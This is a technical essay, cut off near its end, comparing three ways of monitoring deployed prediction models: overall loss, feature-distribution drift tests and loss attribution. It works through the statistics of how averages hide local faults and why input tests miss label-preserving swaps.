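# Monitoring deployed models by overall loss, by feature distributions, and by dividing the loss among features

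## Three ways to watch a deployed model

Model monitoring means measuring a machine-learning model in use to find out whether it still works. A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rule for making predictions from past cases, called its training data. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will need a bed, and shops to estimate which customers will leave. The rule holds only as long as new cases resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. Over months or years, patients and treatments change, and staff reconfigure databases. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, describes monitoring as interpreting measurements to detect failures, diagnose their causes, assess their impact and prescribe a correction.

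In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found that best practices, validated methods and common terms were all at an early stage. They sort monitoring into six categories, of which the relevant one here is functionality, or whether the system continues to work as intended. They focus mainly on generative AI, which produces text or images, while the monitors in this section suit predictive models, which return a number or a category that someone can later check against what happened.

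### From features to loss

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for planning operations. It uses hospital records to predict how long a procedure will keep a patient in the operating room. The data covered 147,000 procedures, each described by 2,185 features. A feature is an input variable, such as the operating room or the patient's age.

Suppose a procedure is scheduled for Tuesday morning. The hospital's software collects the features and sends them to the model, which returns a prediction of 130 minutes. The patient leaves the room after 150 minutes. This actual duration is the outcome, also called the label or the ground truth. Once it is known, the hospital can compute the loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction was. A common choice for durations is the squared error, here (150 − 130)² = 400. Doubling the error to 40 minutes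 would quadruple the loss to 1,600, so large errors count disproportionately.

By the end of the day, a hospital knows how long an operation took, but many other outcomes come late or never. Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, point out that in healthcare an outcome can be expensive to obtain or may require a person to judge the case. When a model predicts events far in the future, there may be no outcome to compare with its prediction.

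A single loss is weak evidence about a model, because even good models sometimes make bad predictions. A monitor therefore summarises the cases in a time window, such as the past week or the latest 1,000 procedures, and compares the result with a reference period in which the model worked acceptably. It raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a limit the team chose beforehand. Shorter windows reveal changes sooner but fluctuate more by chance, while longer ones can dilute a brief fault until it no longer shows.

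A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing harmful has happened, and a missed fault is harm that raises no alarm. Both terms require a measure of harm, which *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives as a statistical test. Let M₀ be the model's performance before deployment, M₁ its performance in a later period, and τ the largest decline its users will accept. A change in the data is a harmful shift if it makes M₀ − M₁ greater than τ. The paper separates this test from one that checks only whether the new data come from the same distribution as the old.

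The two tests can disagree and both be correct. For example, a test of the data may correctly detect that the patients are older than before, even though the model predicts as well as ever. A statistician would call this a true detection because the distribution changed, but an engineer who looks for a fault in the model and finds none would call it a false alarm. The engineer's definition is the one that matters for judging monitors.

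Whether a shift appears harmful also depends on which performance M measures. If M is an average over all patients, a model can fail badly for a small group, improve slightly for everyone else, and show no harmful shift. Dolin and colleagues warn that averages can hide worsening performance for particular groups of patients, and they propose a further test of whether the errors are concentrated somewhere.

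### What each monitor computes

**Aggregate loss** is the average loss, or another performance score, over the cases in a time window. If the squared errors of 1,000 procedures add up to 600,000, the aggregate loss is 600. According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of academic and practitioners' writing, the main way to monitor performance is to compare predictions with outcomes using standard scores such as accuracy or mean squared error. This method requires outcomes and produces a single line on a chart. A rise in the loss means that predictions have got worse on average, but it doesn't show where they got worse.

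**Input drift detection** computes a distance between a reference sample of the features and a recent one, without using outcomes, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a critical value. For a feature with a few possible values, such as the operating room, one can compare the share of procedures with each value. For example, a room might have held 5 per cent of procedures last year and 9 per cent this month. For a numerical feature such as age, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of patients at or below each age in the two samples and measures the largest gap. Some tests compare many features jointly.

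A detector that monitors feature distributions does not need outcomes, so it can run as soon as the features arrive. According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, methods of this type can detect finer changes than error rates can, but the shifts they find may not affect overall performance.

**Loss attribution** divides the loss on a case among the features. The model's loss on the Tuesday procedure was 400 with all the features. If its expected loss without information about any of them was 2,500, the features together account for a change of −2,100. The method might assign −1,900 to the type of procedure, −300 to the room and +100 to the patient's age. This would mean that the type of procedure and the room brought the prediction closer to the outcome, while the patient's age moved it further away. Lundberg and colleagues calculate these shares with Shapley values, a rule from game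 theory that averages each contributor's added effect over all the orders in which the contributors could join.

This type of monitor plots one feature's contribution to the loss over time. If the room feature used to lower the loss and begins to raise it, an engineer knows to examine that feature first. Like monitoring overall loss, this method requires known outcomes. SHAP, a software library that computes these contributions, includes a function for this plot, but its documentation still marks the function as preliminary and subject to change.

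Loss attribution is easily confused with prediction attribution, which divides the model's output among the features and needs no outcomes. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, applied prediction attribution to a model that estimated whether emergency patients at Southampton General Hospital would be admitted. They tracked each feature's weekly contribution to the estimates and found that respiration rate's contribution rose around the onset of COVID-19. A chart like theirs shows that a feature now contributes more to the predictions, but checking whether those predictions are right requires outcomes.

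### Three kinds of change

X denotes the features and Y the outcome. P(X) is the distribution of the features, and P(Y|X) is the distribution of outcomes among cases with given feature values.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of features, P(X), while the probability of each outcome given those features, P(Y|X), stays the same. When the pandemic reached Southampton in early 2020, fewer people walked into the emergency department, fewer came with wounds, and the patients' average age rose. This is pure covariate shift only if a patient of a given age, with given vital signs, was as likely to be admitted as before. Duckworth and colleagues' model performed slightly worse during the pandemic, and they found it difficult to tell whether more patients were of kinds the model had always predicted less well, or whether the relation between features and admission had changed.

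Concept change, which most of the literature calls concept drift, is a change in P(Y|X). For example, in the data of Lundberg and colleagues, ablations, which destroy a small area of tissue, became shorter over time. The same entries in the record then corresponded to less time in the room, so a model trained on the older durations would predict too many minutes. According to Leest and colleagues, changes in the inputs may be harmless, but concept change usually lowers performance and is hard to detect.

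A pipeline fault is an error in how features are recorded, coded or delivered to the model. In the same surgical data, a field about anesthesia went blank for some procedures, although the operating rooms worked as before. Leest and colleagues call such cases unnatural drift, to distinguish them from changes in the behaviour of patients, customers or markets.

In practice the categories overlap. Blank fields alter the distribution of the recorded features, so a pipeline fault may look like covariate shift. They can also alter the relation between the record and the outcome, because "blank" now covers procedures that used to be recorded separately. Dolin and colleagues distinguish a further type, label shift, in which the outcome becomes more or less common while the typical features of each outcome stay the same, as with seasonal influenza. Label shift generally changes both P(X) and P(Y|X).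 They also note that tests for covariate shift assume that P(Y|X) is constant, which usually cannot be verified without a separate test.

Official usage does not always distinguish between these things. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on AI-enabled medical devices lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and infrastructure, and uses "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" interchangeably for all of them. This is convenient when consulting the public but doesn't help anyone trying to repair a model.

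In an example from Leest and colleagues, a shop runs a model that predicts which customers will leave, and a monitor reports a sudden drop in page visits by younger users. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the engineer can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how young customers behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed the data format without telling anyone, in which case the pipeline needs fixing. The alert is the same in all three cases, so the engineer needs other information, such as error logs or the marketing calendar, to identify the cause.

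### The claim of 2019

*Explainable AI for Trees* is mainly about how to explain the output of tree-based models, which reach a prediction through a series of branching questions. Monitoring is one of several applications it covers. The claim about monitoring appears in the methods section of the May 2019 preprint, and a journal published the paper in 2020.

Lundberg and colleagues argue there that a model's overall loss "can hide many important problems". They describe the alternative, monitoring the statistics of the features, as a form of unsupervised anomaly detection, which looks for unusual data without using outcomes, and they consider it prone to both false alarms and missed faults. Their example of a missed fault is a label-preserving swap, in which two feature values exchange names while the outcomes stay the same. If two operating rooms are used equally often and their names are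 swapped in the software, the distribution of the room feature doesn't change, but the model receives the wrong room for every procedure in either. They propose loss attribution because it connects each feature directly with the model's errors, and they tested it on a swap of this kind in a simulated deployment of the surgery model.

One example proves the first part of the claim, that an average *can* hide a problem. It is harder to say how often this happens, how large the hidden problems are, and whether loss attribution finds them better than a simpler remedy, such as computing the average loss separately for each operating room. Later reviews lend the argument some support but do not answer these questions. Leest and colleagues report, based partly on practitioners' accounts, that some shifts do no harm, that some failures produce no detectable shift, and that failures often occur in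 small parts of the input space where overall scores do not reveal them. They do not report how often any of this happens.

Aggregate loss and loss attribution both need outcomes, so a team that can compute aggregate loss also has the data for loss attribution. A team that must wait a year for outcomes can use only input drift detection in the meantime. For that team, the method's faults matter less than whether its alarms are better than none.

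Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim. Mathematics can establish what each monitor can detect in principle, and experiments with planted faults can measure how often alarms and harm coincide. Observations of deployed models, incident reports and surveys of practitioners are less tidy, but only they can show which faults occur outside the laboratory and which monitors people use.

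## Theory: how an average conceals a local fault

Unaffected cases can dilute a fault until the change in the average loss is too small to tell from chance. Improvements elsewhere can also cancel the increase in loss that the fault causes. Collecting more outcomes helps against dilution but not cancellation.

### Dilution

If a fault raises the expected loss by d for a share p of the cases and leaves the rest unchanged, the average loss over all cases rises by p × d. For example, if a hospital has fifty equally busy operating rooms and the loss in one of them rises by 400, the average loss across the hospital rises by 8, say from 600 to 608.

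Whether anyone can detect that rise depends on how much the average fluctuates by chance. Let σ be the standard deviation of the loss, a measure of how much it varies from case to case. The average of n cases then has a standard error of σ/√n, the typical size of its chance fluctuations. Dividing the change in the average by the standard error gives z, the strength of the evidence:

- all n cases: z = pd√n / σ
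- the pn affected cases alone: z = d√(pn) / σ

The average of the affected cases fluctuates more, because there are fewer of them, but it moves by the full d. On balance their evidence is 1/√p times as strong. Since z grows with the square root of n, the aggregate needs 1/p times as many arriving cases to catch up. (The formulas assume that the reference average is exact and that the fault leaves σ unchanged.)

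Companies that run online experiments use the same rule. Many users who are shown a new version of a page never reach the part that differs. According to *Zero to Hero* (2021), analysing only the users who reach it cuts the variance of the estimated effect by a factor of roughly one over their share, or about 20 if 5 per cent reach it. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) likewise shows that including unaffected users shrinks the effect and increases the variance.

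A fault that affects 2 per cent of cases and raises their loss by half a standard deviation raises the average by only a hundredth of a standard deviation. A common alarm threshold is 1.96 standard errors, which chance alone exceeds, in one direction or the other, one time in twenty. The expected change in the average reaches that threshold after (1.96/0.01)² cases, or about 38,400. An engineer who knew which cases were affected would need about 15 of them, which would arrive among the first 770 cases. At 100 procedures a day, collecting those 15 would take about eight days, while detecting the fault from the overall average would take more than a year.

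Even these numbers understate the cases needed, because when the expected change equals the threshold, chance pushes the observed change below it half the time. For an 80 per cent probability of an alarm from the aggregate, about 78,500 cases are needed.

### The price of not knowing where to look

An engineer seldom knows in advance which cases a fault will affect, so the realistic alternative to monitoring one average is to test many groups separately. Suppose the hospital tests one group for each of the 2,185 features in the surgical data of Lundberg and colleagues. With a threshold of 1.96, each round of tests would produce about 109 false alarms even if nothing were wrong.

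The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Here the rate for each test is 5 per cent divided by 2,185, or about 0.0023 per cent, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 4.24. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5 per cent even if the features are correlated, although the correction is then stricter than necessary.

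At the higher threshold the engineer needs 72 affected cases instead of 15, or about 3,600 cases in all. That is still less than a tenth of what the aggregate needs. For the same rise of half a standard deviation, the comparison depends heavily on how widespread the fault is:

| Share of cases affected | Cases needed by the average | Cases needed by 2,185 corrected tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 153,700 | 7,200 |
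| 2% | 38,400 | 3,600 |
| 10% | 1,540 | 720 |
| 50% | 62 | 144 |

The correction multiplies the number of cases needed to detect the fault by (4.24/1.96)², or about 4.7, whatever the size of the group, while dilution multiplies it by 1/p, where p is the share of cases the fault affects. The two factors are equal when p is about 21 per cent. Above that share, monitoring the average detects the fault sooner.

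The calculation favours the search by assuming that one of the tested groups contains exactly the affected cases. A fault might instead affect only elderly patients in one room, and testing a group for every pair of features would require about 2.4 million tests, a threshold of about 5.6 and some 6,300 cases. That is a modest increase for a thousand times as many tests, but the statistics become less trustworthy because the thresholds assume that averages follow a bell curve. The average of a few dozen squared errors, some of them huge, may not follow one closely enough that far from the centre.

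*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off in simulations of language models whose accuracy had declined. Pooling all the questions worked best when every task got worse, while testing the task with the most significant drop worked best when only one did. The paper then applies both tests to real models compressed to make them cheaper to run. One compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.11 percentage points of accuracy over 25,282 questions. The pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, meaning that chance would produce a drop at least that large about one time in five if the versions were equally good. The test on the task with the most significant drop gave 0.014, after allowing for the choice among six tasks. The paper makes 17 comparisons, so one such value is modest evidence, but the difference between the tests is in the direction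 the theory predicts.

Kübler and colleagues also show how to avoid dilution altogether. If an engineer can run the same cases through the old and new versions of a system, a case whose score does not change contributes a difference of exactly zero and adds no noise. They prove that removing all such cases leaves the strength of the evidence unchanged. A hospital could use this after a software update by running one day's procedures through both versions. This would not help if the patients or surgeons had changed, because the hospital cannot observe the same operation under the old conditions.

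### Cancellation

Suppose that the average loss is 0.20 in every group. After a change, the loss rises to 0.38 for 10 per cent of cases and falls to 0.18 for the other 90 per cent. The new average is 0.1 × 0.38 + 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.20, the same as before. The loss has nearly doubled for one case in ten, but monitoring the average cannot detect this, however many more outcomes are collected.

A change in the mix of cases can also conceal a fault, even if no group improves. Suppose half the procedures are easy, with a loss of 0.10, and half are hard, with a loss of 0.30. If both losses rise by a tenth, to 0.11 and 0.33, while the share of easy procedures grows to 59 per cent, the average stays at 0.20 because the larger share of easy procedures offsets the higher losses.

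The improvement and the harm are unlikely to balance exactly in practice, but the average can hide the harm even when they don't. If the improvement is larger, the average loss falls and the change looks like a success. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes this danger in training, where engineers track an average reward instead of a loss. In one run, the reward looked healthy for five steps before the model failed at the sixth, and the paper recommends charting each type of error separately.

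Retraining is likely to cause cancellation because it changes predictions everywhere at once. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) retrained a model that predicts whether people have public health insurance. They measured performance by the AUC, which is 50 for random ranking and 100 for perfect ranking. The overall AUC rose from 69.2 to 73.0, but in one subgroup the retrained model did worse than the original, with an AUC of 41.8. A narrower correction changed the predictions only for people whom the original model had served badly, and it scored 74.8 overall and 66.4 in that subgroup. The 95 per cent intervals for the subgroup are wide, at 25 to 59 for the retrained model and 47 to 84 for the narrower correction, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

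### The case for watching the average

The average is often close to what a model's operator wants to know. If a hospital uses predicted durations to plan staffing, and the loss reflects the cost of a wrong prediction, the aggregate loss measures the average cost of prediction errors per procedure. A fault that barely moves it is then a small problem for the hospital. This argument for the average is weaker if the loss falls on people who cannot share it. In the cancellation example, the total harm is unchanged, but a tenth of the patients bear much more of it.

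Watching the average also takes only one test, with no correction for thousands of groups, and the operator can decide beforehand how much decline to tolerate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, turned this into a monitor with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the engineer measures the loss on a set of cases with known outcomes and computes U, an upper bound on the model's true average loss.
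2. As outcomes arrive after deployment, the monitor keeps updating L, a lower bound on the average loss since deployment.
3. It raises an alarm when L exceeds U + ε, where ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate.

If the true average never rises by more than ε, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen δ, such as 5 per cent. An ordinary test gives that guarantee only for a single look at the data, so someone who checks a chart every morning adds another chance of a false alarm each day. When Podkopaev and Ramdas continuously recomputed an ordinary bound in a simulation, its error rate soon exceeded the nominal 10 per cent.

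A Bonferroni correction can also handle repeated looks by assigning each successive look a smaller part of δ. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that this gave looser bounds than methods designed for continuous monitoring, so real faults would take longer to detect. Their method makes no assumption about how the data change, but it requires a loss with a known maximum. The squared error of a surgery prediction would qualify only if the hospital capped it.

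They tested the monitor on a network that recognises handwritten digits, tolerating a rise in the error rate of up to 10 percentage points. Of several ways of distorting the images, only moving the digit within the frame consistently caused alarms, although it was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. The network remained accurate enough under the other distortions that the monitor raised no alarm. In a second test they added fog to photographs at three levels, and only the heaviest consistently raised the error rate enough to cause an alarm. A detector of any change in the images could have justifiably flagged every distortion in both tests.

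The guarantee limits false alarms but does not cover missed faults. When conditions change over time, the monitor tracks the average since deployment, so old cases dilute new faults just as unaffected groups do. Suppose a model works well for 10,000 cases and its error rate then jumps by 10 points, with a tolerance of 5. The average since deployment reaches the tolerance only after another 10,000 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a fresh test at every time point, but its guarantee is weaker because it limits how often false alarms occur on average rather than the probability that one ever occurs. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), which develops the approach further, shows that the expected delay depends inversely on the rise in average loss, so a fault confined to a small group still triggers a late alarm.

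*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) later extended the monitor so that it needs fewer true outcomes. The extended monitor uses a second model to guess the missing outcomes, then corrects the resulting bias with a small set of true ones. It keeps the same kind of guarantee without assuming that the guesses are good. It still tracks the average over all cases, so it also misses changes that cancel out.

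### Keeping the loss but searching the groups

The simplest way to address dilution and cancellation is to compute the loss separately for groups chosen in advance, such as each operating room, or each diagnosis in a model that reads chest X-rays. *KAISEN* (2026) takes a similar approach with a fairness measure for clinical models, using CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time until a persistent one crosses a threshold. *KAISEN* describes this as an initial probe and notes that little such work exists for clinical AI. A list of groups is easy to explain to hospital staff, but a fault can fall outside the list or cut across several groups.

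Singh and colleagues use the data to find a candidate group. In their method, SHIFT, the analyst first chooses the smallest share of cases that a group must contain and the largest rise in loss to tolerate. The method then runs in two stages, called "Where?" and "How?".

The "where" stage tests whether the loss has risen intolerably in any sufficiently large group. It treats covariate shift and concept change separately, because either can raise the loss. In the example of easy and hard procedures, applying the old losses to the new mix lowers the average by 0.018, which is the effect of covariate shift. Applying the new losses to the same mix then raises it by 0.018, the effect of concept change. SHIFT separates the two effects within groups, where they are less likely to cancel.

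To test for concept change, the analyst splits the data in two. The analyst uses the first part to estimate how much the expected loss has risen for each kind of case, and puts every kind with an estimated rise above the tolerance into a suspect group. The analyst then uses the second part to test whether the loss in that group rose by more than the tolerance. Because the cases in the second part played no role in choosing the group, the analyst performs only one test and doesn't need to correct for the thousands of groups that the search might have chosen. However, splitting the data leaves fewer cases for the test.

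To look for a cause, the "how" stage of SHIFT estimates what the losses would be if the change involved only a given feature or set of features. It then tests whether any group has a large rise in loss that this change doesn't explain. If the test finds no such group, those features remain a possible explanation. Passing the test is weak evidence for them when data are scarce, because the test will then fail to rule out many wrong explanations.

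In one simulation, the relation between features and outcome changed for only 7.8 per cent of cases, and overall accuracy fell by half a percentage point. With 2,000 cases before and after the change, and accuracy near 80 per cent, chance alone would typically move the difference by more than a point. SHIFT detected the change in 56 per cent of runs, which is far better than the average could do, but it still missed the fault almost half the time.

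The tests on real data show more about diagnosis than about hidden faults:

- **Health insurance.** A model trained on people in Nebraska lost 13.7 points of accuracy when applied to Louisiana. SHIFT found a group, about half of the Louisiana data, that lost 19.4 points.
- **Hospital readmission.** A model from an academic hospital lost 6.1 points at a hospital serving poorer patients. SHIFT found a group of 42 per cent with a drop of 15.4 points, and both "how" tests pointed to the number of emergency visits. Singh and colleagues then discovered that the two hospitals extracted this feature differently. After they corrected it, the test for covariate shift no longer found a significant drop in any group.
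- **Online comments.** A model that labels toxic comments was 1.3 points less accurate on comments mentioning women than on the rest. SHIFT found evidence of a group, at least 5 per cent of the comments, with a drop of more than 5 points.

Monitoring the average would have revealed the first two declines, but not their causes. The readmission example is a good argument for using SHIFT to find a pipeline fault after an alarm. Only the comments example resembles a problem that an average conceals, and it compares two kinds of text. None of the three examples follows a deployed model over time.

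Dolin and colleagues propose testing for concentrated errors by recording whether each prediction was correct, pairing that result with the patient's features, and checking whether the joint distribution of features and correctness has changed. If errors move from younger to older patients while the total number stays the same, accuracy doesn't change but the joint distribution does, so the test can in principle detect the shift.

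The joint distribution includes the distribution of the features, so this test can raise the same false alarms as input drift detection. It could also raise an alarm when the model improves. Unlike SHIFT, the test has no tolerance for small or harmless changes.

Dolin and colleagues present no experiments, but Singh and colleagues ran a test of this form as a comparison in their simulation. They used maximum mean discrepancy, one of the measures of distance between distributions that Dolin and colleagues list as suitable. With ten features, the test detected the fault in 6 per cent of runs, barely more than the 5 per cent expected without a fault. Other versions may do better, but Dolin and colleagues name low power with many features as an open problem. They also leave open how to find the affected patients after an alarm.

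### What a search misses and costs

A search ignores any group smaller than the minimum size, however poorly the model performs on it. Singh and colleagues recommend a minimum that leaves at least 100 cases in the group. A fault affecting 2 per cent of cases would therefore require 5,000 cases with outcomes, and there might never be enough cases of a rare disease. Lowering the minimum does not help, because a test on a handful of cases has little power.

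A group must also be describable from the recorded data. If predictions fail only for one surgeon's patients, and the record includes neither the surgeon nor anything closely related, no search will isolate those patients. Even when the record is complete, an alarm may show only roughly who is affected. SHIFT recovered the group with 74 per cent accuracy in the simulation with the 7.8 per cent group, and with 42 per cent accuracy in a similar simulation with covariate shift.

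SHIFT compares two fixed sets of data, so a hospital that ran it every week would accumulate false alarms unless it corrected for repeated testing. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for generative AI, where judging each answer can be expensive. An auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the system performs below a set standard in a group of the auditor's choice. If every sufficiently large group meets the standard, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5 per cent. Reaching 20 units is therefore evidence that the system falls below the standard in some group, whichever groups the auditor tried and whenever the auditor stopped.

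In their experiments this sometimes took as few as 20 judged answers, because the auditor could concentrate on suspicious groups. The number needed depends on how well the auditor picks those groups. Zhou and colleagues warn that a system that passes a weak auditor's tests may still fail on cases the auditor didn't choose.

All these searches require outcomes from the affected group in particular. To collect 100 known outcomes from a group that makes up 2 per cent of patients, a hospital needs 5,000 patients if it learns every outcome, and 50,000 if it learns only one in ten.

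## Theory: what input distributions can and cannot reveal

A search for groups on which the model is failing cannot begin until outcomes arrive. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that this takes 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. Input drift detection avoids the wait, but it tests whether the inputs have changed, not whether the predictions have got worse.

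### How an input test works

An input test measures the distance between the features in a reference window and those in a current window. The engineer sets the alarm threshold so that the distance would rarely exceed it if the data had not changed, for example 1 per cent of the time.

For a numerical feature such as age, the distance may be the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap. Suppose 55 per cent of the reference patients are 60 or younger, against 47 per cent of the current patients, and no other age cutoff gives a larger gap. The distance is then 0.08. With 1,000 patients in each window, this exceeds the 1 per cent threshold of about 0.073, so the software raises an alarm.

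The chi-square test is the usual choice for a categorical feature. It compares the count in each category with the count expected if nothing had changed. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 reference procedures and 90 of the 1,000 current ones took place in a particular room. If nothing had changed, the best estimate would be 70 in each window. The test squares each deviation from the expected count, divides it by that count, and adds up the results for this room and for all the other rooms together. The total here is 12.3, well above the 1 per cent threshold of 6.6.

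Both tests examine one feature at a time. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together, using a measure of how similar two cases are. A common measure is exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between two patients' records and σ sets how quickly similarity declines with distance. It equals 1 for identical records and approaches 0 for very different ones. The squared discrepancy is:

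MMD² = average similarity within the reference window + average similarity within the current window − 2 × average similarity between the windows

If both windows come from the same distribution, current patients should resemble reference patients as much as reference patients resemble each other, so the expected discrepancy is zero. To find the threshold, the software can pool the two windows, split the pool at random many times and recompute the discrepancy for each split. The 1 per cent threshold is the discrepancy that only 1 per cent of the random splits exceed.

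This procedure is slow because each computation compares every pair of cases. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) divides the windows into batches and compares only matching batches. With 5,000 cases in 50 batches, this takes tens of thousands of times fewer comparisons than 1,000 random splits of the full windows.

Another way to compare all the features is to train a classifier to tell the windows apart. The engineer labels each case "reference" or "current", trains the classifier on some of the cases and tests it on the rest. If the windows are the same size, accuracy of about 50 per cent means the classifier has found no difference, while accuracy of 70 per cent means the distributions differ. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, warns that the engineer must first remove features that merely track time. A case number that rises every day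 would separate any two windows perfectly, even if nothing of interest had changed.

### Alarms without harm

If a hospital tests each of the 2,185 features in the surgical data at the 1 per cent level, it should expect about 22 alarms per window by chance on unchanged data. A correction for many tests, described in the previous section, removes most of these, but it does not remove alarms about real differences that are too small to matter.

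Such alarms become more common as the windows grow. Suppose patients' ages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 18 years. With 1,000 patients in each window, the average age must change by about 3.3 years for the expected Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap to reach the 1 per cent threshold. With a million patients in each, a change of about five weeks is enough. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a commercial monitoring service that therefore tests whether the new data could have come from a distribution within a chosen distance ε of the old one. A difference smaller than ε then shouldn't cause an alarm, however many cases there are.

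Choosing ε well requires knowing how much change the model can tolerate, which the features alone do not reveal. A large change may be harmless because the model ignores the feature. For example, a decision tree that branches on age only at 65 gives the same prediction to patients of 40 and 50. If their operations also take equally long, replacing one group with the other affects neither the predictions nor the errors. A shift towards easy procedures even lowers the average loss, but an input test would still raise an alarm.

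Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022), in *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, found statistically significant drift in the features and predictions of three real data sets, while the models' performance remained stable. Significant drift can therefore be harmless. Because performance did not decline, the results don't show whether the same tests would have given useful warning of a decline.

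### The choice of windows

The result also depends on which periods the engineer compares. With a fixed reference window, ordinary changes accumulate until almost every new window looks abnormal. Solozobov found this in 11 years of loans from the US lender Lending Club. In the later years, natural drift alone pushed a combined drift score to its maximum, so the score could no longer distinguish data with planted faults from normal data. The individual measures in the score still differed between the data with and without the planted faults, but a lender in operation has no copy without the faults to compare against.

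A reference window that moves forward with the data avoids this accumulation, but a slow change may then never produce a large difference between one window and the next.

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that no choice of windows reliably recovers the true change. In their example, a measurement varies around a mean that rises by 1 every ten time steps, going from 0 to 9 over 100 steps. Cutting the data in half gives averages of 2 and 7. Cutting after the first ten steps captures the starting mean of 0 accurately, but compares it with the average of all later steps, which is 5.

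They also call drift detection ill-posed, mainly because nobody can check the answer. In real data the true date of a change is usually unknown. If a model improves after an alarm and retraining, the improvement does not prove the alarm was right, because retraining on recent data often helps anyway.

To test whether drift detectors are worth having, one study compared several ways of updating a model on 11 streams of real or partly real data. Two of the methods were random forests, which combine many decision trees, retrained at regular intervals without drift detection. When all the forests learned on the same schedule, one of these two had the highest accuracy on each stream, ahead of a forest with built-in drift detectors.

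This is good evidence against using detectors to decide when to retrain, at least where outcomes are plentiful. It is less relevant to using them to find faults. Regular retraining also needs outcomes, and after a swap of room names it would teach the model the wrong names. The model would then fail again when someone corrected the names. Gower-Winter and colleagues themselves say that detection is not pointless, and they ask for methods that show where and how the data changed.

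### Faults that leave the inputs unchanged

Suppose operating rooms A and B are each used for 2 per cent of procedures. Procedures last 60 minutes on average in A and 180 in B, and nothing else in the records distinguishes the two groups. Someone then swaps the two names in the software. Each name still appears in 2 per cent of the records, but the model now predicts 60 minutes for procedures that average 180, and 180 for procedures that average 60. Its predictions are off by an average of 120 minutes for 4 per cent of procedures.

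No test of the inputs can detect this swap. Such a test uses only the recorded features, and the swap leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the test's result has the same distribution as before. A test that raises an alarm on 1 per cent of unchanged windows will also raise one on 1 per cent of windows with the swap.

The same is true of anything that software calculates from the features by a fixed rule. A deployed model is such a rule, so the distributions of its predictions, its confidence scores, its prediction attributions, and its disagreement with a second fixed model do not change either. The attribution charts that Duckworth and colleagues drew for Southampton's emergency department would show nothing unusual after a swap like this.

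Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, derives a general form of this limit for models that rank company shares. Let δ be the total variation distance between the distributions of the input window before and after a change, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of changed windows that raise an alarm and the share of unchanged windows that don't. For any detector that uses only scores computed from the inputs:

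best possible balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + δ) / 2

If δ is 0.1, no such detector can score above 55 per cent. If δ is 0, the limit is 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin. Larger windows help when the features have changed slightly, because δ grows with the number of cases, but δ stays at zero for any window size if the features' joint distribution has not changed.

Sanderink tested both situations on a standard set of small photographs, using a monitor that pooled error estimates for 10,000 images. Its AUC was 95.5 when corruption of the images caused the errors and exactly 50 when only the correct labels had changed. Error estimates that don't require outcomes can thus be useful, provided the cause of the errors is visible in the inputs.

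Solozobov found similar results for 1.37 million loans. Planted changes in the features moved the drift measures substantially, but a planted concept change left all of them exactly the same in every window. The concept change could not have moved them, because Solozobov altered the outcomes and left the features alone. The result confirms that the software works as intended, but does not show how common such changes are among real loans.

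Concept change may rarely occur without covariate shift. Tan and colleagues point out that a monitor without outcomes can still detect a mixture of the two. A pandemic, for example, brings different patients to a hospital and changes how staff treat them. An input test may then raise a useful alarm, but it cannot show that the relation between features and outcomes has changed.

The average loss would reveal the swap of rooms A and B once the durations were known. An extra error of 120 minutes in 4 per cent of cases adds 0.04 × 120² = 576 to the mean squared error, nearly doubling the 600 in the earlier example. The swap in *Explainable AI for Trees*, however, caused no visible change in the overall loss. A swap can therefore go undetected by both input tests and the average loss, but only if it raises the loss much less than swapping rooms A and B does.

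### When other features reveal the swap

The swap of A and B is undetectable only because the two rooms are equally busy and nothing else in the record distinguishes their procedures. If 2 per cent of procedures took place in A and 3 per cent in B, the swap would change how often each name appears. With about 3,200 procedures in each window, the expected difference would reach the 1 per cent significance threshold of a chi-square test.

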